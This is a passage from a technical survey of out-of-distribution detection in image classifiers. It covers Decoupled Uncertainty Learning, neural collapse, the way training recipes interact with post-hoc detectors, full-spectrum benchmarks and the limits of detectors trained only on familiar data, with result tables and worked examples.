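Zhang and colleagues' Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL) tries to avoid the compromise by having the network represent two kinds of uncertainty. The network predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of plausible class probabilities rather than a single set. The distribution has one positive parameter α_k per class, and these parameters add up to α₀. The predicted probability of class k is α_k/α₀, and α₀ measures how tightly the plausible probabilities cluster around that prediction.

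For the classes dog, cat and rabbit, the parameters (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1) both give "dog" a probability of 0.8. The second distribution is much more spread out. Its differential entropy, a measure of spread, is −2.62, compared with −4.24 for the first. Zhang and colleagues call this spread distributional uncertainty and use it as the detector score. The classifier takes its label from the predicted probabilities, so the detector can flag a picture as unfamiliar without changing the label.

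Prior networks, an older method, use the same distribution but train outliers towards (1, 1, 1). This target has a wide spread but also gives every class the same probability, so it creates the same pressure on the labels as outlier exposure. DUL's loss avoids this:

Loss = CE(p(x), y) + λ max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ KL(p(x̃) ‖ p₀(x̃))

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on familiar pictures. In the other two, x̃ is an outlier, h and p are its current distributional uncertainty and predicted probabilities, and h₀ and p₀ are their values before tuning. The second term encourages h to rise by at least a margin m, and the third penalises any change in the probabilities. In the example, the third term does not penalise changing an outlier's parameters from (80, 10, 10) to (8, 1, 1), but it does penalise changing them to (1, 1, 1).

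The total uncertainty about the label is the sum of distributional uncertainty and data uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the picture itself. This sum holds only if distributional uncertainty is measured as mutual information instead of differential entropy. If training raises distributional uncertainty and holds the total fixed, data uncertainty must fall. In the example, the total is 0.64 for both distributions, but data uncertainty falls from 0.63 to 0.55. Zhang and colleagues observed the same pattern on pictures of textures.

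The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Noisy accuracy, all ImageNet classes | FPR95, all ImageNet classes | Noisy accuracy, 597 classes | FPR95, 597 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no outliers | 87.35% | 41.96% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| SCONE | 78.80% | 7.02% | 84.68% | 8.02% |
| Prior network | 85.52% | 4.28% | 79.23% | 17.27% |
| DUL | 88.01% | 5.89% | 87.93% | 6.87% |

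With both sets of outliers, DUL matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had an FPR95 of 6% to 7%. Other methods rejected more out-of-distribution inputs when trained on all ImageNet classes, but they all lost accuracy. On ImageNet-200, DUL had the highest accuracy under noise (75.6%) and the lowest FPR95 (49.1%) of the methods compared.

DUL preserves tolerance to small input shifts but doesn't clearly improve it. Its average error over all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C was 23.7%, compared with 23.6% for ordinary training. Better accuracy on corrupted images would still require another method, such as augmentation.

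### Neural collapse

The conflict may also arise in the features. In *neural collapse*, which often appears late in training, the features of all the pictures in a class end up close to a single point, the class mean. The class means spread out as evenly as possible, so with three classes they point 120 degrees apart. The last layer's weights line up with these means, and the classifier in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest.

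Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, argue that stronger collapse helps rejection but harms generalisation. Their main measure of collapse is

NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/K

Σ_W is the covariance of features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse. If a single feature has a mean of 1 for dogs, a mean of −1 for cats, and a variance of 0.5 within each class, NC1 is 0.25. Reducing that variance to 0.02 lowers NC1 to 0.01.

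Tight clusters leave more empty space for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an aeroplane's features lie 1.5 units from the average of the dog features. Distance can't single out the aeroplane if dogs lie up to 2 units from that average, but it can if they all lie within 0.3 units.

However, collapse removes differences that another task may need. If every dog has the same features, a classifier can't use them to tell a boxer from a poodle.

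Harun and colleagues measure this kind of generalisation by freezing the network, training a new classifier on its features with labelled pictures from another dataset, and recording the error. The datasets include flowers, birds and aircraft, and most of their classes were not in the network's training data. This measures transfer to new tasks, whereas tolerance means labelling a blurred picture of a dog correctly without retraining. Collapse could even help tolerance if it pulled the blurred picture's features towards those of clear dog pictures.

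Harun and colleagues use different layers for the two aims. They split the network into an encoder, whose features serve for transfer, and a projector of two further layers, which leads to the classifier and serves for rejection. They discourage collapse in the encoder by adding this term to the loss:

−(1/N) Σₙ log( distance from picture n to its nearest neighbour )

The sum covers the N pictures in a batch, with every feature vector scaled to length one. The term is 0.69 for a nearest-neighbour distance of 0.5 and 3.0 for a distance of 0.05, and it grows without limit as two pictures' feature vectors approach each other. Harun and colleagues call this entropy regularisation, but it spreads out features rather than making predictions uncertain. They also replace the encoder's batch normalisation with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other pictures in the batch.

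To encourage collapse in the projector, the method fixes the projector's weights in the evenly spread pattern described above and scales its output to length one. The table shows results averaged over eight other datasets, after training on 100 ImageNet classes and with energy as the detector score.

| Network | Features | NC1 | Transfer error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
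| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary network | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In all three networks, the encoder was better for transfer and the projector was better for rejection. Using each for the task it suited improved on the ordinary network in every case, though the vision transformer's transfer gain was negligible. Error on clean, familiar pictures rose by less than one point.

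The rejection results are poor in absolute terms. A detector that ignored the picture would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18 were no better than guessing. The training used label smoothing, which harms some detectors and may have contributed. One of the "unfamiliar" test datasets also consists of cat and dog breeds, including Chihuahuas and boxers, although the 100 training classes include Chihuahuas, boxers and tabby cats. A detector that correctly accepts those pictures gets a worse score.

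The link between collapse and rejection also looks weaker when the comparison is between projectors and not between layers. Harun and colleagues tried several variants of the VGG17 network:

| Variant | Projector NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| Output not scaled to length one | 0.579 | 68.9% |
| No spreading term in the encoder | 0.260 | 67.5% |
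| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| Projector with one layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Fixed weights in the classifier too | 0.088 | 69.5% |

In the second and third rows, less collapse went with worse rejection, which fits the theory. The last four rows don't fit it, because their projectors had collapsed more than the main version's but rejected fewer unfamiliar pictures. The one-layer projector had nearly the same NC1 as the main version but was 22 points worse at rejection.

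Harun and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.77 between collapse and rejection across the layers of a VGG17. Later layers differ from earlier ones in many ways besides collapse, so this correlation doesn't show that collapse affects rejection.

Earlier work on distance preservation seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, that collapse harms rejection. The two can be reconciled because NC1 measures only familiar pictures. Tight clusters help rejection if unfamiliar pictures fall between them, but harm it if the network maps those pictures into the clusters. The result also depends on the detector. Jimenez and Katzfuss got good results by measuring densities in earlier, less collapsed layers, whereas Harun and colleagues used only the energy score.

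### One output for two purposes

Zhang and colleagues ran a further experiment that bears on whether the conflict is inherent. They added DUL's third term, which holds an outlier's predicted probabilities at their old values, to outlier exposure and to energy-margin training.

| Training on CIFAR-10, all ImageNet classes as outliers | Noisy accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 72.57% | 6.63% |
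| Outlier exposure, probabilities held | 87.41% | 29.56% |
| Energy margin | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| Energy margin, probabilities held | 87.45% | 6.17% |

Accuracy under noise recovered fully in both cases. Outlier exposure then lost most of its benefit for rejection, but energy-margin training kept nearly all of it. The difference arises because MSP is one of the class probabilities, so it cannot fall while they are held fixed. Energy can still rise because it also depends on the overall level of the logits.

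Much of the measured conflict therefore comes from using one output for two purposes. The results of Harun and colleagues can be interpreted similarly. They conclude that a single feature space can't serve both aims, but their projector is a fixed function of the encoder's features, so those features already contain all the information it uses to reject a picture. Only the way of reading that information differs. Augmentation can also help with both aims, as AugMix did on ImageNet.

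A second output can't help when a shifted familiar picture and an unfamiliar one have the same features. If heavy noise hides the difference between a dog and a wolf, a cat-and-dog classifier has to accept both or reject both. How often this happens depends on the shift and on the unfamiliar classes.

Separate outputs can also move the problem from the label to the detector. With DUL, heavy noise raised the average distributional uncertainty of familiar CIFAR-10 pictures from −21.2 to −14.6, in the same direction as for unfamiliar ones. The network may label a noisy picture of a dog correctly but still flag it as unfamiliar, so the operator never uses the label. Zhang and colleagues computed FPR95 with only clean pictures on the familiar side, so their tests don't measure how often DUL rejects noisy familiar ones, but a full-spectrum test would.

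## Comparisons across training recipes and detectors

In the experiments so far, the same training method has often helped one detector and harmed another. Most tested only a few methods with a few detectors, so it is hard to tell whether their results hold for other combinations. Krumpl and colleagues tested far more. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe, and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on all of them. None of the recipes was designed to improve rejection.

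One network followed the original ResNet recipe and served as the baseline. Fifteen were trained adversarially, 22 used data augmentation (including mixup and CutMix), and seven learned their features through contrastive or self-supervised training. Ten used recipes that combine many techniques to maximise accuracy, and one kept its spatial filters at random values. The unfamiliar inputs were OpenOOD's five near-OOD and far-OOD sets for ImageNet, two "extreme" sets (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing), and synthetic images that imitate problems such as a failed sensor.

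Because the architecture and training data stay the same, larger networks or different data cannot explain the results. However, the study uses only one network per recipe, and some recipes train for longer than others, so small differences may come from chance or extra training. It also measures accuracy only on clean images, so it does not test tolerance to small input shifts.

### Accuracy and rejection

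Researchers have often assumed that a more accurate classifier is also better at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Mariani, Klomp and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found some support for this on CIFAR-10. When they changed one training setting at a time, detection mostly improved with accuracy, but mixup raised accuracy and made detection with MSP worse.

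Krumpl and colleagues found that the assumption holds only up to the plain baseline's accuracy of 76.19%. They compared accuracy and AUROC using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.38 for networks up to the baseline accuracy, −0.082 for those from the baseline upwards, and 0.04 over all the networks.

A correlation of −0.082 is very weak. Its square is 0.007, so accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in AUROC ranks among the more accurate networks. The paper reports a p-value far below 0.001, which a correlation this small could not reach with only 56 data points. The calculation must therefore treat each network's results with different detectors and unfamiliar sets as separate data points. These results are not independent, so the evidence for a correlation is weaker than the p-value implies.

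Most of the rising part comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on the most harmful small changes to each picture. The table shows accuracy and AUROC, averaged over all detectors and unfamiliar sets, for different values of ε, the maximum total length of a change.

| ε | Clean accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.90% | 88.90% |
| 0.5 | 73.22% | 87.50% |
| 1 | 70.50% | 85.99% |
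| 3 | 62.86% | 79.85% |
| 5 | 56.15% | 74.45% |

Very mild adversarial training did little harm, with a mean AUROC of 88.86% at ε = 0.05. Stronger training lowered both accuracy and AUROC. Krumpl and colleagues note that it also shrinks the gaps between logits, which fits the earlier argument that flattening a network's response can hide the differences a detector uses.

The table does not show that low accuracy itself harms rejection. A network trained only on repainted ImageNet pictures had an accuracy of 60.2% but a mean AUROC of 84.7%, almost five points higher than the more accurate network with ε = 3. The network with random filters was also more accurate, at 74.9%, but its mean AUROC was lower, at 79.8%.

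Recipes that give almost the same accuracy can also differ greatly in rejection.

| Recipe | Clean accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| AutoAugment (augmentations chosen by automated search) | 77.52% | 89.54% |
| PixMix, 90 passes | 77.43% | 88.07% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| A3 (one of the high-accuracy recipes) | 77.45% | 79.07% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.37% | 79.02% |

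These accuracies lie within 0.3 points of each other, but the AUROCs span almost 11 points. The most accurate network in the study, trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe, reached 80.92% accuracy but a mean AUROC of only 74.33%, about the same as the adversarially trained network with ε = 5. Above the baseline accuracy, AUROC therefore falls steeply for some recipes and not at all for others, which is why the overall correlation is weak.

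Calibration error was also a poor guide to AUROC. The correlation between them was −0.17, and it came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks.

### Compressed features

To see why some accurate networks are poor at rejecting out-of-distribution inputs, Krumpl and colleagues compared the features of the plain baseline with those of networks trained with mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2. TorchVision 2 combines mixup and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a running average of the weights. Accuracy rose in that order, from the baseline to TorchVision 2, while the features became more compressed. Their total variation fell, their vectors got shorter and they varied along fewer directions.

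One of the measures is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the features effectively use. If vᵢ is the variance along direction i, the ratio is

(Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

Four directions with a variance of 1 each give a ratio of 4. If one direction has a variance of 3.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the total is the same but the ratio is only 1.2. It is then difficult to detect an unfamiliar picture that differs from the familiar ones along a direction the network hardly uses. TorchVision 2 also made the features much sparser, with more than 100 times the plain baseline's share of near-zero values.

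As the range of the largest logits narrowed, those of familiar and unfamiliar pictures also overlapped more. The table shows the effect on two detectors, with iNaturalist's plants and animals as the unfamiliar inputs. The study uses OpenOOD's software, which treats unfamiliar inputs as positive, so FPR95 here is probably the share of familiar pictures flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

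| Training | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| Mixup | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

ReAct was the better detector on the plain baseline and the worse one on TorchVision 2. It caps unusually large features before computing the energy score, which works if unfamiliar pictures produce a few large features and familiar ones do not. For example, if a familiar picture has the features (2, 2, 2), an unfamiliar one has (0, 0, 5), and the score is the sum of the features, the scores are 6 and 5. Capping each feature at 2.5 leaves the familiar score at 6 but lowers the unfamiliar one to 2.5. If heavy regularisation instead gives the familiar picture the features (0, 0, 6), the same cap lowers both scores to 2.5, so they no longer differ.

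SCALE has a similar weakness, because its multiplier depends on the ratio between the sum of all the features and the sum of the largest 15%. If no picture has more than 15% of its features above zero, this ratio is 1 for every picture, and SCALE multiplies every picture's features by the same number. Real networks need not be this sparse, but the example shows how a training recipe can weaken the signal that the detector uses.

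### Pairings of network and detector

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC comes from the type of unfamiliar input, the network, the detector, and combinations of these.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Category of unfamiliar input | 34.2% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network | 9.7% |
| Detector | 7.1% |
| Pairing of detector and category | 5.3% |
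| Pairing of network and category | 3.4% |
| Combination of all three | 8.7% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The share of variation attributed to the pairing of detector and network is the part that their separate averages don't explain. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 90% on one network and 70% on another, while detector B has 70% on the first and 90% on the second. Both detectors and both networks average 80%. Knowing only the detector or only the network wouldn't help predict the result, so all the variation comes from the pairing.

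In the study, the pairing of network and detector mattered more than either alone. The pairing's share rose to about a third when the near-OOD sets were excluded, because nearly all the detectors struggled with those inputs. These percentages depend on the networks and detectors in the study, which included heavily attacked networks that few operators would choose for ordinary classification.

SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely. GRAM was more consistent, with an average rank of 6.54. It records which features in many layers of the network tend to be active together on training images, and measures how far a new input departs from those patterns. Its average AUROC was only 1.7 points lower than on the plain baseline. The drop was 2.2 points for fDBD, which measures the distance from an input's features to the decision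 boundaries. GRAM and fDBD depend less on the absolute size of the features than ReAct and SCALE do.

GRAM's good results also depend on the implementation. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested GRAM on a plain ResNet-50 and reported an AUROC of only 61.7% on near-OOD inputs and 79.7% on far-OOD inputs. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which uses intermediate layers as the original method does.

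Krumpl and colleagues tuned the settings of ReAct, SCALE and several other detectors separately for each network, using validation images that included unfamiliar ones. OpenOOD takes these unfamiliar images from the same collection as one of its far-OOD test sets, although it keeps the pictures separate. An operator might not have such images for tuning. ReAct's collapse on TorchVision 2 is more striking because its cap had been tuned for that network. MSP and GRAM had no settings to tune.

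### Other architectures

A smaller test with four vision transformers gave similar results. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at rejection. Detectors such as ReAct and SCALE did much worse on them than detectors based on distances or feature statistics. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear advantage at rejection for transformers over a ResNet-50, even though the transformers were about five points more accurate.

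Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why SCALE can fail on newer architectures. In a ResNet, a ReLU makes every feature in the second-to-last layer zero or positive. Many newer networks allow negative features, which can make SCALE's ratio small or negative. If the features are (3, 2, 1) and only the largest counts as a top feature, the ratio is 6/3 = 2. With (3, 2, −6), the ratio is −1/3, so SCALE shrinks the features instead of enlarging them. Even with positive features, an assumption behind SCALE's theory failed in three of the four main OpenOOD set-ups.

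Their own detector, RAS, replaces an input's largest feature with the average largest feature of the training pictures, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. If the averages are 6, 2 and 1, the features (0, 9, 3) become (1, 6, 2). Only the order of the features then affects the energy score. The table gives average AUROC over OpenOOD's unfamiliar sets for ImageNet.

| Network | Energy | ReAct | SCALE | RAS |
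|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8% | 84.3% | 59.1% | 83.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.4% | 77.9% | 60.1% | 83.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 79.1% | 68.6% | 81.5% |

SCALE was the best of these on the ResNet-50 and the worst on the other three networks. RAS was more consistent and needed no tuning. The networks differ in both architecture and training, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. It also used only images, as did the other comparisons in this section.

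### Four training objectives

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, changed the loss itself. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with three alternatives on a ResNet-18, with five runs each:

- Prototype loss learns a typical feature vector for each class and pulls each picture's features towards the one for its class.
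- Triplet loss compares a picture with one from the same class and one from another class. It is max(0, d₁ − d₂ + 1), where d₁ and d₂ are the squared distances to these two pictures. With d₁ = 0.5 and d₂ = 1.2, the loss is 0.3.
- Average precision loss ranks pictures by their score for each class and penalises pictures of other classes that rank too high. If the only two dogs rank first and third for "dog", the precision is 1 at the first dog and 2/3 at the second. The average is 0.83, so the loss is 0.17.

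Each cell gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23% / 90.98% | 80.94% / 80.46% | 83.54% / 91.16% |
| Prototype | 87.87% / 91.28% | 79.95% / 79.85% | 80.78% / 89.73% |
| Triplet | 88.85% / 92.25% | 76.95% / 80.50% | 74.44% / 84.70% |
| Average precision | 88.80% / 92.34% | 79.32% / 77.68% | 82.47% / 90.54% |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent training loss for OOD detection. Triplet and average precision loss beat it on CIFAR-10, but cross-entropy was best on ImageNet-200 and had the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-100. Models trained with triplet loss also classified in-distribution images poorly when there were many classes. Their accuracy on ImageNet-200 was 68.1%, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy.

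Genç and colleagues gave each loss a detector that suits it. Triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image, and the others used MSP or the entropy of the class probabilities. The results therefore compare loss-detector pairs, and a different detector could change the ranking. The researchers also searched only a modest range of training settings, which may have disadvantaged the less familiar losses.

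### Misclassified familiar pictures

Part of the link between accuracy and rejection comes from pictures of known classes that the network misclassifies. Krumpl and colleagues split the test pictures of known classes into those each network classified correctly and those it misclassified. The table gives AUROC for three detectors across all the networks and types of unfamiliar input.

| Groups compared | MSP | Nearest-neighbour distance | GRAM |
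|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled and unfamiliar | 90.72% | 89.13% | 89.67% |
| Mislabelled and unfamiliar | 67.70% | 83.96% | 89.66% |
| Correctly labelled and mislabelled | 84.75% | 63.15% | 50.03% |

MSP was the best of the three at separating correctly labelled pictures from unfamiliar ones, but it scored many mislabelled pictures as low as unfamiliar ones. GRAM's scores were almost unrelated to whether the label was correct.

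Overall AUROC is the average of the first two rows, weighted by the network's accuracy on familiar pictures. For MSP at 76% accuracy, it would be 0.76 × 90.72 + 0.24 × 67.70 = 85.2%. At 56% accuracy, with nothing else changed, it would be 80.6%. MSP can therefore appear to get better at rejection only because the classifier makes fewer mistakes, while GRAM's result would stay the same.

Whether this is a fault depends on the operator's aim. MSP's flagging of a mislabelled dog may suit someone who wants to avoid wrong labels, but someone looking for new species would have to sort through many familiar animals. Networks trained with mixup or CutMix were an exception, since all the detectors separated unfamiliar pictures from mislabelled familiar ones about as well as from correctly labelled ones.

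### Full-spectrum results

Classifiers mislabel many more familiar pictures under covariate shift. In OpenOOD v1.5, counting shifted ImageNet pictures as familiar lowered MSP's AUROC from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD inputs and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD inputs. ASH had the highest near-OOD AUROC of any detector on the plain network in the standard test, at 78.2%, but fell to 60.5% with the shifted pictures included, slightly below MSP.

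Guglielmo and Masana give newer full-spectrum results that include RAS. Their figures for the older detectors match OpenOOD's, so they are not independent confirmation of those results. The table shows average AUROC over the five near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| Detector | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, full-spectrum | ImageNet-200, standard | ImageNet-200, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.5% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 61.4% |
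| Energy | 84.0% | 66.7% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 82.5% | 66.3% | 88.5% | 62.8% |
| ReAct | 87.2% | 73.6% | 88.1% | 60.9% |
| ASH | 88.7% | 76.3% | 89.3% | 67.2% |
| RAS | 86.6% | 70.3% | 89.5% | 63.6% |

Every detector lost at least 12 points on ImageNet and 22 on ImageNet-200. Part of this difference arises because shifted pictures make up a much larger share of the familiar data in the ImageNet-200 test. The restyled pictures in ImageNet-R cover exactly the 200 classes of ImageNet-200, so the smaller test includes all of them but only about a fifth of the clean pictures. With SSB-hard as the unfamiliar data, energy had an AUROC of 47.6% on ImageNet-200 and nearest-neighbour distance 44.1%, both worse than guessing.

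The ImageNet average also makes it hard to see how poorly detectors handle shifted pictures. The in-distribution set contains 45,000 clean pictures and 50,000 shifted ones (30,000 from ImageNet-R, 10,000 from ImageNet-V2 and 10,000 from ImageNet-C). Including the shifted pictures lowers MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 60.8%, so its AUROC on those pictures alone must be about 47%. This means that MSP rates a shifted picture of a known class as less familiar than a picture of an unknown class slightly more often than not.

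This is partly because the classifier gets most of the shifted pictures wrong. Its accuracy is 76.2% on clean pictures and 54.4% on the whole mixture, which implies about 35% on the shifted ones. The full-spectrum test counts every flag on a shifted picture as an error, even though an operator may prefer a flag to a wrong label. The drop in AUROC therefore overstates the practical harm of these flags, but it also reflects the classifier's lack of tolerance to the shifts.

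Training can reduce the problem, as the AugMix results showed. MOS, which trains the classifier with classes sorted into larger groups, had the smallest near-OOD drop in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, from 72.9% to 66.2%. However, its accuracy on clean images was 72.8%, more than three points below the plain network's.

Detectors can remain sensitive to shift even when they use a model pretrained on web images. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-based detectors with different kinds of familiar pictures. Detection was best with the original ImageNet pictures, followed by ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. Training on a few examples per class, as CoOp does, widened the gap in detection between ImageNet-V2, which contains ordinary photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains other visual styles. Adapting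 CLIP to a task can therefore make its detectors more dependent on the style of the training pictures.

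## Whether unfamiliar inputs are flagged reliably

An operator needs a detector that works on kinds of unfamiliar input it hasn't been tested on. Li and colleagues argue that a detector built on an ordinary classifier can't do this reliably, whatever the training method or score. Logit scores such as MSP reflect how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign. Feature scores such as Mahalanobis distance reflect how far an input's features are from those of the training images. Li and colleagues call these detectors misspecified because neither kind of score measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

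### Uncertainty about the label

Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes but carry only one label, and classifiers tend to be more uncertain about them than about other pictures of familiar classes. When Li and colleagues used logit scores to distinguish these photographs from pictures of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%.

An unfamiliar picture can also get a confident label. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it pictures of dogs. Its confidence on the dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the dogs from the trucks.

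They also tested 14 larger models, with ImageNet as the familiar data and three sets of unfamiliar pictures. FPR95 averaged 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the largest logit, energy and entropy, but individual results varied widely. On pictures of textures, MSP wrongly accepted 71% with a ResNet-18 and 48% with the largest DINOv2 model. Using the largest logit with that DINOv2 model reduced the rate to 34%. On new kinds of object, the same model wrongly accepted 56% with MSP and 45% with the largest logit.

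Li and colleagues got worse results on text, using a version of the language model BART that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, FPR95 was 95.0% to 95.7%, no better than guessing. On QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, it was 82.6% to 88.4%. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so this is covariate shift, and under the usual convention a detector should accept it. QNLI is a fairer test because its task is different.

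### Information missing from the features

Detectors can also fail because of feature collapse, where a network gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the unfamiliar class. The network labelled 95% of the familiar pictures correctly, but the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network may not have learned features that distinguish cats from dogs, because fur, for instance, would be enough to separate cats from the two vehicles.

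This is an extreme case because there are only three classes. A network trained on ImageNet has to distinguish many breeds of dog, so it needs finer features. To find out how much information larger models lack, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures and tested it on others from the same sets. An ordinary detector has no unfamiliar pictures to train on. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the linear classifier's error (one minus its AUROC) was over 5% on a difficult set of new classes. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier or features from an earlier layer might separate more of the pictures.

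The best ordinary detector did clearly worse than the linear classifier, so missing information explains only part of the problem. It isn't possible to tell from familiar pictures alone which features will matter. Li and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation in the features, choosing the number that worked best on a given unfamiliar dataset. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average across four models. But in the transformer they examined most closely, the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection of the others worse.

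*Decodable but Not Detectable* reports a similar gap in 19 settings that include documents and newsgroup posts. A linear classifier trained on labelled familiar and unfamiliar examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted on familiar data alone matched it. But the gap was sometimes small. With memos as the unfamiliar class, the best detector reached 0.937 and the linear classifier 0.985. With scientific documents, the figures were 0.862 and 0.959.

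A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows what such detectors lack. The ideal score compares how common an input is among unfamiliar inputs with how common it is among familiar ones:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

Training on familiar data provides information only about the density of familiar inputs, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs are both normally distributed with variance 1, with means of 0 and 2 respectively. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar distribution treats inputs as less familiar the farther they are from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 85.5%. Treating higher inputs as less familiar gives 92.1%, even though this is a very poor model of the familiar data.

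Li and colleagues conclude that a better model of familiar data can be a worse detector. The perfect model is still a sensible default when nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will be. If the mean of the unfamiliar inputs were −2 instead, the perfect model's AUROC would still be 85.5%, while the one-sided detector's would fall to 7.9%.

### Bayesian uncertainty and more training data

Bayesian methods treat a network's weights as uncertain and average the predictions of many plausible settings. The uncertainty of the average prediction has two parts:

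total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each setting + disagreement between settings

Disagreement can fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs because it comes from having limited training data and shrinks as the data grow. Suppose a model's output is θx, the weight θ starts with a variance of 1, and every familiar example has x = 1. If each example adds 1 to the inverse of the variance, n examples reduce the variance of θ to 1/(1 + n). For an unfamiliar input with x = 5, the output's variance is then 25/(1 + n). This falls from 2.5 after 9 examples to 0.025 after 999, so disagreement almost disappears even though the input is unlike anything in the training data.

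Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer on ResNet-18 features to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network with fixed weights. SNGP lost its uncertainty in a similar way in the earlier curve-fitting test.

The decline depends on the score. In the example above, the unfamiliar input's variance is always 25 times that of a familiar one, so ranking inputs by variance works equally well at any n. MSP computed from the averaged predictions stops reflecting this difference as n grows, because the variance becomes too small to affect the probabilities. Uncertainty also doesn't shrink in feature directions absent from the training data, although real training data usually vary at least slightly in every direction.

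### New classes or new styles

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built the *ImageNet-OOD* test set to separate new classes from the changes of style that often accompany them. Its 31,807 pictures cover 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes the familiar ImageNet classes, so the new and familiar pictures were collected in the same way. The researchers removed classes that overlap with familiar ones, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed living things, because ImageNet's categories for them overlap inconsistently, and classes that people can't reliably tell from a familiar one, such as viola from violin.

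The table gives average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks for five of the nine detectors tested. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an input's features depart from the main directions of variation in the training data. The familiar pictures are ordinary ImageNet images in the first two columns and restyled ImageNet-R images in the last.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R |
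|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from a different source, but none of the nine detectors beat MSP by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD. This suggests that much of the newer detectors' advantage came from differences in source, though the two sets also contain different classes.

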